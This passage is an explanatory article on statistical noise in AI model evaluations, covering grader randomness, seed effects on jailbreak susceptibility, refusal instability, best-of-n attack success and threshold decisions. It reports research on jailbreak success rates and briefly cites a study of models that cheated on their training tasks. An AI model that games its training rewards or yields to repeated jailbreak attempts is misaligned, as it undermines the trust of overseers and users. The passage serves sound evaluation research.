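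Yuan and colleagues also tested the models with random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7. In BF16, the spread in average AIME scores ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 points across six set-ups with 16 runs per problem, and from 0.2 to 0.9 points with 64. The researchers describe numerical noise as an additional source of variance on top of sampling, but sampling alone would produce differences of about this size. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of solving each problem, fresh draws would give a spread of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. Greater precision didn't consistently reduce the spread either, as one of the DeepSeek models with 64 runs had a larger spread in FP32 than in BF16.

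A simpler reading is that a rounding error changes one token, and the remaining random draws then apply to a different text, much as if the tester had picked a new seed. If so, numerical noise stops testers from repeating a run exactly but adds little to the variety that sampling already produces. This noise matters most to testers who use temperature zero and assume that one run is enough.

### Tools and the test environment

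An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. After each step, it receives new text from these tools, which can differ between trials even if the model's own calculations don't. A search engine may return its results in a different order, or a program may time out and return an error. The model then continues from different text, which has the same effect as a change of token.

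Small failure rates add up over a long task. If an agent makes 40 tool calls and each has a 1 per cent chance of timing out, 33 per cent of trials will include at least one time-out. Some agents will try again, while others may give up or take a worse route. The effect on the score therefore depends on the task and on how well the model recovers. The experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Yuan and colleagues used single replies without tools, so they don't capture this source of randomness.

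Environmental noise can also affect many trials at once. If a website goes down for an afternoon, every trial that needs it may fail, and a hundred such failures provide little more evidence about the model than one. If testers don't reset the machine between trials, a file left by one trial may help or hinder the next. Spreading trials over different days and machines reduces the number that a single outage affects. Testers can also record the tools' responses and replay them, but this works only until the model takes a step that it didn't take in the recording.

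### Graders that change their verdicts

When the grader is a language model, it has the same sources of randomness as the model under test. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from the Japan AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider's software used its default of 1.0. When Tamba repeated the same grading 20 times, some borderline items switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50 per cent on a single item.

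Setting the grader's temperature to zero reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. One or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the software could choose only the most likely token. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer let users set a temperature. Tamba's figures describe borderline items, so they don't measure how often the verdict of a complete test would change. That depends on how many items are borderline and how close the total is to the pass/fail threshold.

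Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, give an example in which the grader always labels seven of ten replies harmful and labels the other three harmful half the time. The measured rate can be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent, although the replies haven't changed. They would cross a 75 per cent threshold seven times in eight, on average.

The paper's experiments treat the measured success rate of jailbreaks as a random variable. They used two graders and five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and varied how many harmful verdicts in a row the grader had to return before a jailbreak counted as a success. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the measured rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, but made no difference at a grader temperature of zero. Raising the temperature from zero to 1 lowered the rate by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from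 86 to 32 per cent, occurred under the ten-verdict rule. The paper's summary describes this 54-point change as an increase, which doesn't match its detailed results.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rates from a single verdict are too high. The results don't establish this, because their ten-verdict rule is stricter and counts a reply as harmful only if the grader judges it harmful all ten times. If a grader recognised harmful replies 95 per cent of the time, this rule would miss about 40 per cent of them, which could lead a safety test to clear an unsafe model. A majority vote would reduce the noise without this bias towards "safe". The test set also had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points. Different seeds for generating the jailbreaks changed the rate by up to 20 points in most cases and by 50 in one.

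Noise in individual grades doesn't always change how well the average grades rank replies. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a grader scored 30 replies for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation for one reply rose from 0.07 points at temperature zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still ranked the replies about equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88 to the intended level of sycophancy. However, the replies came from three widely separated levels, which makes them easier to rank than replies close to a threshold.

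Temperature made even less difference in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), where a DeepSeek model marked 1,151 answers to structured exam questions. Its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. An average over so many answers can hide changes in individual marks, but the result suggests that a noisy grader can give a stable total when there are many items and clear marking rules. Giving the grader an incorrect reference solution affected the error far more than temperature did, raising it to about 0.36.

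### Models from the same recipe

Random choices during training affect the model itself. Developers usually start with random values for a model's parameters and feed it the training text in a random order. The main stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Changing the random seed at either stage gives a different model, even if the data and methods are the same.

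Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such models differ in which jailbreaks work on them. They used 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often each prompt got a reply that wasn't a refusal.

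They then compared the models in pairs. The correlations in the table below are corrected for the limited number of replies, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The last column is based on the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model of each pair. It gives their success rate on the other model as a share of their success rate on the first.

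| How the two models differ | Correlation across prompts | Relative success of the most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Pretraining seed and data | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Changing only the pretraining seed altered the models' weak points almost as much as changing both the seed and the data. Researchers can't avoid this by reusing the seed, because numerical noise during training is enough to make two runs produce different models. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware, and the new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds.

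Prompts that often worked on one model still usually worked on the others, but their exact ranking changed. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the most successful one was the same for both models in 27 per cent of pairs with different pretraining seeds, and in 67 per cent of pairs that differed only in post-training seed. A developer who found and fixed one model's worst weakness would therefore often need to look for a different one after retraining.

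The choice of data accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks worked overall, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the post-training seed. These estimates are rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 70 per cent for the data. The pattern in the correlations is much better supported, since it held in all 25 data sets and in models with 150 and 300 million parameters. Nobody has repeated such an experiment on the largest models, where a single pretraining run costs far more.

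Capabilities can differ even more sharply between models that differ only in their random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share of successful seeds rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

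This is another explanation for emergent abilities. A researcher who trains one model at each size could see a smooth rise or a sudden jump in performance, depending on the seeds. The scoring rule didn't cause the split, because the models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced "right or wrong" with a continuous measure of error. The probability of learning the method changed gradually with size, even though each model either learned it or didn't.

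They found similar groups in language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued the training. They did this with 80 seeds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, some of the models scored close to zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the gap is mostly due to whether a model had relearned how to answer in the right format. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, scored about 25 per cent or higher with every seed.

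In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler false one. On sentences that distinguished the two rules, most of the six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored zero.

The MMLU result suggests that larger models may reliably learn skills that smaller ones learn only by chance. But threshold tests often measure skills that models are just beginning to acquire, and the seed mattered most at that stage in these experiments. If one model fails such a test, another trained the same way with a different seed might pass it.

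Randomness in training doesn't make a test result less reliable if the developer releases the same model it tested, because every copy has the same parameters. The result is less reliable when developers apply it to a different model, such as a retrained version or the finished version of an early model. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which models that shared all but the last 1 per cent of their pretraining text still differed in their refusals after identical post-training. Repeating the important test items on the final model costs little compared with training it.

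Variation between training runs also matters when researchers claim that one training method is safer than another. Thousands of replies from one model provide a lot of information about that model, but it is still only one example of what the method produces. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks, acknowledges that error bars based on replies can understate this variation. It therefore repeats its comparisons with each run counted as one observation. With four or five runs per method, the smallest possible p-value was 0.008, however many replies were collected.

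### Making inference deterministic

Developers can remove randomness from inference, the process of running a finished model, by setting the temperature to zero or reusing the same seeds, and by installing software like Thinking Machines Lab's to deal with batch effects. That software doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. Running everything in FP32 also reduces differences between machines, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative method stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

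Exact repeatability lets an outside auditor rerun a failed item and see the same failure. It also lets a developer who changes a safeguard check whether that change, rather than a difference in server load, altered a reply. Repeatability helps with training too. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own replies. Small numerical differences between the software that generated the replies and the software that trained the model made one run collapse. Training went smoothly when the numbers matched exactly, though a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

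Repeatability can also improve security. Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who takes over a server and hides pieces of a stolen model in its ordinary replies by changing which tokens it picks. A checker that knows the seed can recalculate which tokens the server should have picked. Legitimate noise can mask some of the thief's changes, but on a model with 30 billion parameters, their method limited the hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower.

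But a repeatable result is still only one sample of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request on 10 per cent of attempts. With a fixed seed and deterministic software, it will give the same response every time, and for nine seeds in ten that response will be a refusal. A tester who ran the test a hundred times with one of those nine seeds would get a hundred refusals and learn no more than from the first. Users with other seeds would still get the harmful reply one time in ten.

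Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *Stochastic CHAOS* to make a much broader case against determinism. They distinguish three kinds of stability: bitwise determinism, where the output is identical every time; distributional reproducibility, where different outcomes keep occurring at the same rates; and semantic stability, where the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They want testers to aim for stable rates and meanings instead of identical output. Stable rates are indeed what testers need when the threshold is a rate, such as harmful replies in 10 per cent of trials.

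The stronger claims against deterministic inference are that it hides emergent abilities, damages reasoning and makes models look safer than they are. Most of these claims concern temperature zero, which is only one form of determinism. With repeatable software, a tester can run the same item at a temperature of 1 with 100 different seeds. Each reply is repeatable, and the 100 replies together still estimate how often each outcome occurs. Methods that solve a problem several times and take a vote also work with a list of fixed seeds. The objection therefore applies to tests that use only one reply per item, whether or not that reply is repeatable.

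The paper's experiment on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, doesn't separate these issues. Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on the original questions and on reworded and deliberately confusing versions, then calculated what share of its accuracy each model kept on the altered versions. They compared a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote over ten answers at a moderate temperature. Claude, for example, kept 79 to 82 per cent of its accuracy with the single answer and 85 to 91 per cent with the vote.

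The vote used ten answers, so the gain may come from the extra answers instead of the randomness. If a model picks the right one of two options on 60 per cent of independent attempts, a majority of nine attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. A fairer test would have compared one answer at temperature zero with one randomly sampled answer. A vote also discards the disagreement between answers, which Joshi and colleagues want testers to examine.

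They also argue that relying on single deterministic answers rewards memorisation, as happened with GLUE, where models soon matched human scores but did badly on reworded questions. This is a good reason to use new and varied questions, but it is less relevant to randomness, since a model that has memorised an answer can repeat it at any temperature.

Joshi and colleagues' safety claim has the best support, because it follows from simple probability. A single run will usually miss a harmful reply that occurs once in a hundred attempts. The size of the effect in their tests is harder to interpret, because they report that the dangerous replies emerged when testers both took many samples and varied the wording of the prompts. Some of those replies may owe more to the new wording than to chance. They accept that deterministic inference is useful for finding faults, checking whether an update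 broke something, and the kind of training described above.

Outside testers who use a company's model over the internet can't control the server's software or its load, and sometimes can't set the temperature. The company may also update the model without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI gives users a seed setting and a code that identifies the current system, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

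## What an average success rate leaves out

Suppose two models average 50 per cent on the same 100-item test. Model A always passes the same 50 items and always fails the other 50. Model B has a 50 per cent chance of passing each item. If testers run each item once, they see about 50 passes from either model and can't tell the two apart. A second run would show the difference, because model A would repeat its results exactly, while about half of model B's results would change.

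A's results vary only between items, while B's vary only between trials of the same item. Most real models vary in both ways. The mix determines how much testers gain from running more trials and how much a user gains from trying again after a failure.

### The uncertainty of an average

If a model passes an item with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail trial is p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the model always passes or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when p is one half.

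Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as random draws from a much larger pool of possible items, because testers usually want to know about a skill and not about a particular list of questions. Chance then affects the score in two ways, through the choice of items and through the outcome of each trial. With n items and K trials on each, the variance of the average score is

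(between-item variance + mean within-item variance / K) / n

The between-item variance is the variance of the items' per-attempt success rates, p, and the mean within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. Averaging K trials on each item divides the within-item part by K, because lucky and unlucky trials partly cancel out. Only adding more items can reduce the error from having drawn unusually easy or hard ones.

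Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.25, but it is all between items for model A and all within items for model B. The table gives the standard error of each model's score (the square root of the score's variance) in percentage points for a test of 100 items.

| Trials per item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 |

More trials make B's score much more precise but don't improve the precision of A's. The testers would need 2,500 items to reduce A's standard error to one point.

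Sometimes testers care only about the items in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are all public and of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In such cases the between-item term drops out, leaving mean within-item variance / (nK). Model B's standard errors stay the same, but A's falls from five points to zero, even with one trial per item.

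Most tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to estimate how a model would do on tasks outside the test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recent software flaws to find out how well it attacks flaws in general, so the choice of those 20 is a source of error. Treating them as a random sample is also optimistic, since nobody can draw at random from all the flaws that exist. Similar items also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A hacking test with ten tasks on the same piece of software could have a similar problem.

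### How much repetition helps in practice

Miller considers a case where items' success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Compared with running one trial per item, running two cuts the variance of the score by a third, running four cuts it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

On a real test, the gain was smaller. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of the problems, so most of these models were more like A than B. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14 per cent for the typical model and 23 per cent for the most variable one.

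Those figures come from a temperature of 0.3, which keeps replies fairly consistent. Wang examined many more tests and found that, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, within-item variation tended to be the larger part in comparisons of two models. He also found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p describes fairly well how per-attempt rates are spread around an average of p. For a single model, that distribution implies an even split between the two kinds of variation, so unlimited repetition would halve the variance and reduce the standard error by 29 per cent.

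A common mistake is to treat every trial as independent evidence. Five trials on each of 100 items give 500 results, and if these were all independent, a score of 50 per cent would have a standard error of 2.2 points. For model A, the correct standard error is 5 points for new items and zero for these 100 items. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their data. This method gave a margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set.

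Whether to pay for more trials or more items depends on their prices. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best number of trials per item is

√(within-item variance × cost of a new item / (between-item variance × cost of a trial))

On their test, a second trial of each item is worth running when a new item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a trial, and five trials are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Expert-written hacking or biology tasks could easily cost that much. Testers also need at least two trials per item to separate the two kinds of variation and tell whether they have a model like A or one like B.

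Repetition can help much more when testers compare two models on the same items. Models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the variation between items cancels out when testers subtract one model's results from the other's. According to Wang, testers comparing overall scores from single trials of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, could reliably detect a difference of 11 points or more. Comparing item by item lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over many trials lowered it to between 2 and 4. A developer could use this method to check whether a new model is more capable than the last one, but it doesn't help with a fixed threshold, which has no item-by-item results to subtract.

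### Why a lower temperature doesn't remove the uncertainty

Testers could also try to remove within-item variation by lowering the temperature. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature, because the change may only move the variation elsewhere.

In one of his examples, a model takes a true-or-false test, and at a temperature of 1 its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the items. At temperature zero, it always gives whichever answer was more likely at temperature 1. Like model A, it then gets half the items right every time and the other half wrong every time. The variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the items gives the testers no new information.

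The average can also change with temperature. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from one third to 100 per cent, the model scores 67 per cent on average at a temperature of 1 and 75 per cent at zero. It would be below a 70 per cent threshold at the first temperature and above it at the second.

On CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand code, Wang found that within-item variation was larger than between-item variation at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For tests where the answer is a single token, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct token directly from the model, which gives the per-attempt rate without any trials. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length or uses tools before it answers.

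Repeated trials also share the same wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variation into three parts: item difficulty, prompt wording and differences between runs. They ran each wording only once, so they treat their figure for wording as an upper limit that may include some run-to-run variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that averaging reduces only the variation that a test samples. A hundred trials with one wording give a precise rate for that wording but don't show what the rate would be with others.

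### Mixed responses in refusal tests

Larsen's study of refusals measured how much responses to the same request varied in a safety test. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and each had twenty trials, one for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds.

A request counts as mixed even if only one reply in 20 differs, so the share of mixed requests, 18 to 28 per cent, depends on the number of trials. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of complying with a request and otherwise refused, the chance of mixed replies would be 18 per cent in 20 trials and 63 per cent in 100. Larsen gives a stricter measure, the share of requests where fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, which was between 6.7 and 12.0 per cent. The share of mixed requests also depends on how partial replies are labelled. It averaged 24.9 per cent when they had their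 own label, 17.8 per cent when they counted as compliance and 11.4 per cent when they counted as refusals.

The share of unstable requests varied by subject. In one analysis, 89 per cent of 112 copyright requests fell below the 16-out-of-20 level, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the average instability applies to the most dangerous subjects.

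Larsen then asked how far a tester can trust a single trial. In the October 2026 version of the paper, one trial of Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among all twenty in 92.5 per cent of cases (92.4 per cent in the December 2025 version). The 92.5 per cent figure pools four temperatures, although a test normally uses only one. Agreement was 98.7 per cent at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

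These figures are probably too high, because each trial is compared with a most common label that it helped decide. Suppose a model refuses exactly half the time and complies the other half. Neither label is the right one, yet a single trial would match the most common label in its own set 69 per cent of the time on average with five trials, and 59 per cent with twenty.

The agreement rate also depends on the grader. This rate is how often a single trial picked at random from the twenty would have the most common label, which equals that label's average share of the trials. It was 92.5 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader and 94.4 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the apparent variation in the model's behaviour comes from the grader. At temperature zero, another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but Claude still gave mixed labels to the replies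 for nine of them.

The most common label across repeated trials is a poor standard of correctness for a safety test. If a model complies with a dangerous request on 40 per cent of attempts, the most common label is "refuse". A trial in which the model complies then counts as an error, even though testers need to know that it can comply. The 40 per cent rate would be more useful than either label.

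Instability on single requests has much less effect on the overall refusal rate. Suppose 28 per cent of the 876 requests each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being refused, and the rest always got the same response. With one trial per request, the overall refusal rate would have a standard error of only 0.9 percentage points between runs. On a test with 50 requests, it would be 3.7 points. This kind of randomness is therefore unlikely to change whether a model meets a refusal-rate threshold on a large test, unless its rate is within a point or two of the threshold. It can easily change the result under a rule that no request may ever get a harmful reply.

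### Success in at least one attempt, or in every attempt

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The table gives both for five attempts, averaged over the items. The last row is for a model whose rates follow the Beta distribution that Wang found to be typical.

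| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Typical spread | 50% | 75% | 25% |

More attempts don't help Model A, because it will never solve an item it hasn't already solved. Model B solves almost every item at least once but almost never solves one five times in a row.

To calculate these figures, testers have to apply the formula to each item and then average the results. If they put A's average of 50 per cent into the formula, they would get 97 per cent, which is right for B but far too high for A. They also need a way to estimate the rate for k attempts from a limited number of trials. If a model succeeded in c of its n trials on an item, the chance that k of those trials, picked at random, include at least one success is

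1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, this gives 78 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 20 per cent into the simpler formula gives 67 per cent, which is too low on average.

Success in at least one attempt is usually the better measure for a test of misuse, because an attacker can discard the failures. Success in every attempt is the better measure of reliability, both for a model that has to work without supervision and for a safeguard that has to hold every time. A model that refuses a request on 99 per cent of independent attempts has only a 37 per cent chance of refusing it a hundred times in a row.

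Larsen applied similar reasoning to the refusal data, which covered twenty trials for each of 3,504 combinations of model and request. The model complied at least once in only 454 of these combinations, or 13 per cent. Among those, the median number of attempts someone would expect to need was two, and 69 per cent would yield compliance within five.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. Wang compares a model that solves every problem 10 per cent of the time with one that always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The first averages 10 per cent and the second 50. If a program can check the answers, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, the first model overtakes the second after seven attempts, when it has solved 52 per cent of the problems, and reaches 90 per cent after 22. Without a way to check, the user couldn't pick out the correct answers from the mostly wrong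 ones. Attackers can often see whether a software attack worked, but instructions for making a dangerous substance usually provide no such check.

Testers may want to know how often at least one attempt would succeed if they made far more attempts than they can run. They can't calculate this from the average success rate for one attempt, because it also depends on how the rate varies between items. If every item has a 1 per cent rate, 100 attempts per item will produce at least one success on about 63 per cent of items. If attempts always succeed on one item in a hundred and never on the others, the average is also 1 per cent, but the share of items with at least one success stays at 1 per cent however many attempts there are. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the spread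 of rates in 100 attempts per item and use it to predict the result for 1,000.

Any such forecast depends heavily on the items with the lowest success rates, which are the hardest to measure. An item with a rate of 0.1 per cent will show no successes in 100 trials about 90 per cent of the time, which makes it look the same as an impossible one. But it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

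### The cost of a success

How many times an attacker tries depends on the price of each attempt, so Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one of Irregular's cybersecurity challenges, which involved a misused encryption method, a leading model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224. In another, the model had to move through a network and use a recently published flaw. It succeeded more often, in 4.16 per cent of runs, but each run cost $40.18 on average, so a success cost about $965.

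Cost per success can lead to a different verdict from the success rate. The encryption challenge had the lower success rate but cost less to solve. Testers using a threshold of 10 per cent would clear the model on both challenges, while testers using a threshold of $1,000 per success would clear it on neither. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved if relevant attackers could afford to keep trying.

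The expected cost is an average, and the real cost varies widely between attackers. With a 1.7 per cent success rate, half of all attackers would succeed within about 41 attempts, or roughly $155, and one in ten would need more than 134 attempts, or $510. The estimate may also rest on very few successes. Two successes in 120 runs would give a cost of $229 per success, but one would give $457 and three would give $152.

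Averaging the cost per success over several items hides the difference between A and B. If every run cost $10, both models would have an expected cost of $20 per success over the whole test. B's expected cost would be $20 on every item, but A would solve half the items for $10 each and never solve the other half, however much was spent. The cost per success is therefore most useful when calculated for each item separately.

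Irregular accepts that the cost measure doesn't suit every attack. An attacker who tries many poorly defended systems can tolerate a high failure rate. An attacker who targets a single well-guarded system may alert the defenders with the first failure and lose access, so a high chance of success within a few attempts matters more than cost. Costs also change. A task that costs $500 today might cost $50 next year, which would move a model across a cost threshold even if its success rate stayed the same.

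### Time horizons as response curves

A response curve can use task difficulty in place of the input. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, does this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to measure how long a task the models can handle. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's probability of success at different task lengths. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success.

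The horizon is measured by how long a task takes a human. A model with a four-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a human four hours, and it doesn't necessarily work for four hours itself.

How much a model seems to improve on earlier ones can depend on the success rate used to compare them. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

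These two figures are enough to work out the whole curve. If t is the human time and H the 50 per cent horizon, the logistic formula is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b × log₂(H/t)))

where b is the slope, or how quickly the odds of success change each time the task length doubles. H is 289 minutes, and P is 0.8 when t is 27 minutes. Odds of 80 to 20 are 4 to 1, so b × log₂(289/27) must equal ln 4. The logarithm on the left is 3.42 and ln 4 is 1.386, which makes b about 0.405. The curve then gives these success rates:

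| Human time for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

This curve is very flat. Halving the task length from the 50 per cent horizon raises the success rate only to 60 per cent, and the task must become about 115 times as long for the rate to fall from 80 to 20 per cent. A small change in the success rate required for a threshold therefore has a large effect on the horizon, which halves when the requirement rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

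Chance in the test results matters for the same reason. *How to game the METR plot*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the 95 per cent interval for the model's 50 per cent horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks. The discussion also questions whether a logistic curve is the right shape. There is some reason to doubt it, since the curve would put the model's 99 per cent horizon at about 7 seconds, which is far too short to be a useful estimate. Checking that figure would require many very short tasks.

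The curve could be flat even if the model is more erratic on some tasks than on others. Two tasks that take a person five hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, perhaps because one is similar to its training data. At the 50 per cent horizon, the model could be like A, which solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, or like B, which solves every task half the time. Both would give the same point on the curve.

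The slope of 0.405 corresponds to a total standard deviation of about 4.5 doublings of task length. As a rough calculation, suppose tasks of the same human length varied in difficulty for the model with a standard deviation of 4 doublings. The randomness within each task would then need a standard deviation of only 2 doublings to produce the observed curve, because the squares add (4² + 2² is about 4.5²). The model would be much more consistent on any single task than the overall curve suggests.

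Repeated trials on the same tasks can show how much each kind of variation contributes. For a test of misuse, that breakdown could matter more than the horizon itself. Given five attempts at each task of 4 hours 49 minutes, a model like B would succeed at least once on 97 per cent of the tasks, while a model like A would still succeed on 50 per cent.

### What rate counts as having a capability?

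In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, had models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one round, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later round, the figure was 6 of 10.

Whether either result shows that a model has the capability depends on the success rate the definition requires. A result of 3 of 10 is enough if the model must succeed at least once, but only the later result passes if it must succeed more often than not. OpenAI describes what a model at its Critical level can do but doesn't specify how often it must succeed.

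The number of attempts available to an attacker makes a large difference:

| Rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |

An attacker who can retry freely would find a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time nearly as useful as one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The second model is twice as dangerous if the attacker gets only one chance. Neither would be reliable enough for someone who needed every attack to work. A threshold for misuse should therefore state the number of attempts it assumes as well as the success rate.

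Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the rate. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent would get three or fewer successes about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. All ten attempts were on the same range, so more attempts would only give a more precise success rate on that network. AISI would need more ranges to find out whether the model could attack a different one.

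## Judging which side of a threshold a model is on

Testers who see a model succeed in 3 of 10 attempts may have to decide whether its true success rate is above a threshold. They could wrongly clear a model that is above the threshold or raise a false alarm about one that is below it. How often each mistake happens depends on the rule they use to decide, the number of trials and the model's unknown true rate.

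### The chance of each verdict

Suppose the line is a per-attempt rate of 50 per cent. The testers run ten independent trials and flag the model if it passes five or more. If p is the model's true rate, the chance of exactly k passes is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

and adding this up for k = 5 to 10 gives the chance of a flag. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent gets a flag 83 per cent of the time, so the testers wrongly clear it 17 per cent of the time. They wrongly flag a model with a true rate of 40 per cent 37 per cent of the time.

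A test's operating characteristic is a curve that gives the chance of each verdict for any true rate. The rule for flagging a model is a sharp threshold, but randomness in the trials smooths the curve into an S-shape. The table gives the chance of a flag for tests of three sizes, each with the threshold at half the trials.

| True rate | 5 or more in 10 | 50 or more in 100 | 500 or more in 1,000 |
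|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 50% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 55% | 74% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With 100 trials, the testers wrongly clear the 60 per cent model only 1.7 per cent of the time. But extra trials barely help with a model exactly at the threshold. Its observed rate gets closer to 50 per cent, but is still about as likely to land above it as below. The figure of 62 per cent for ten trials is above 50 per cent only because a tie counts as a flag, and ties become rarer as the number of trials grows.

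*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for factories. Manufacturers often approve a production process if an index of its precision, calculated from 20 to 50 measurements, is at least 1.33. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches one half as the number of measurements grows.

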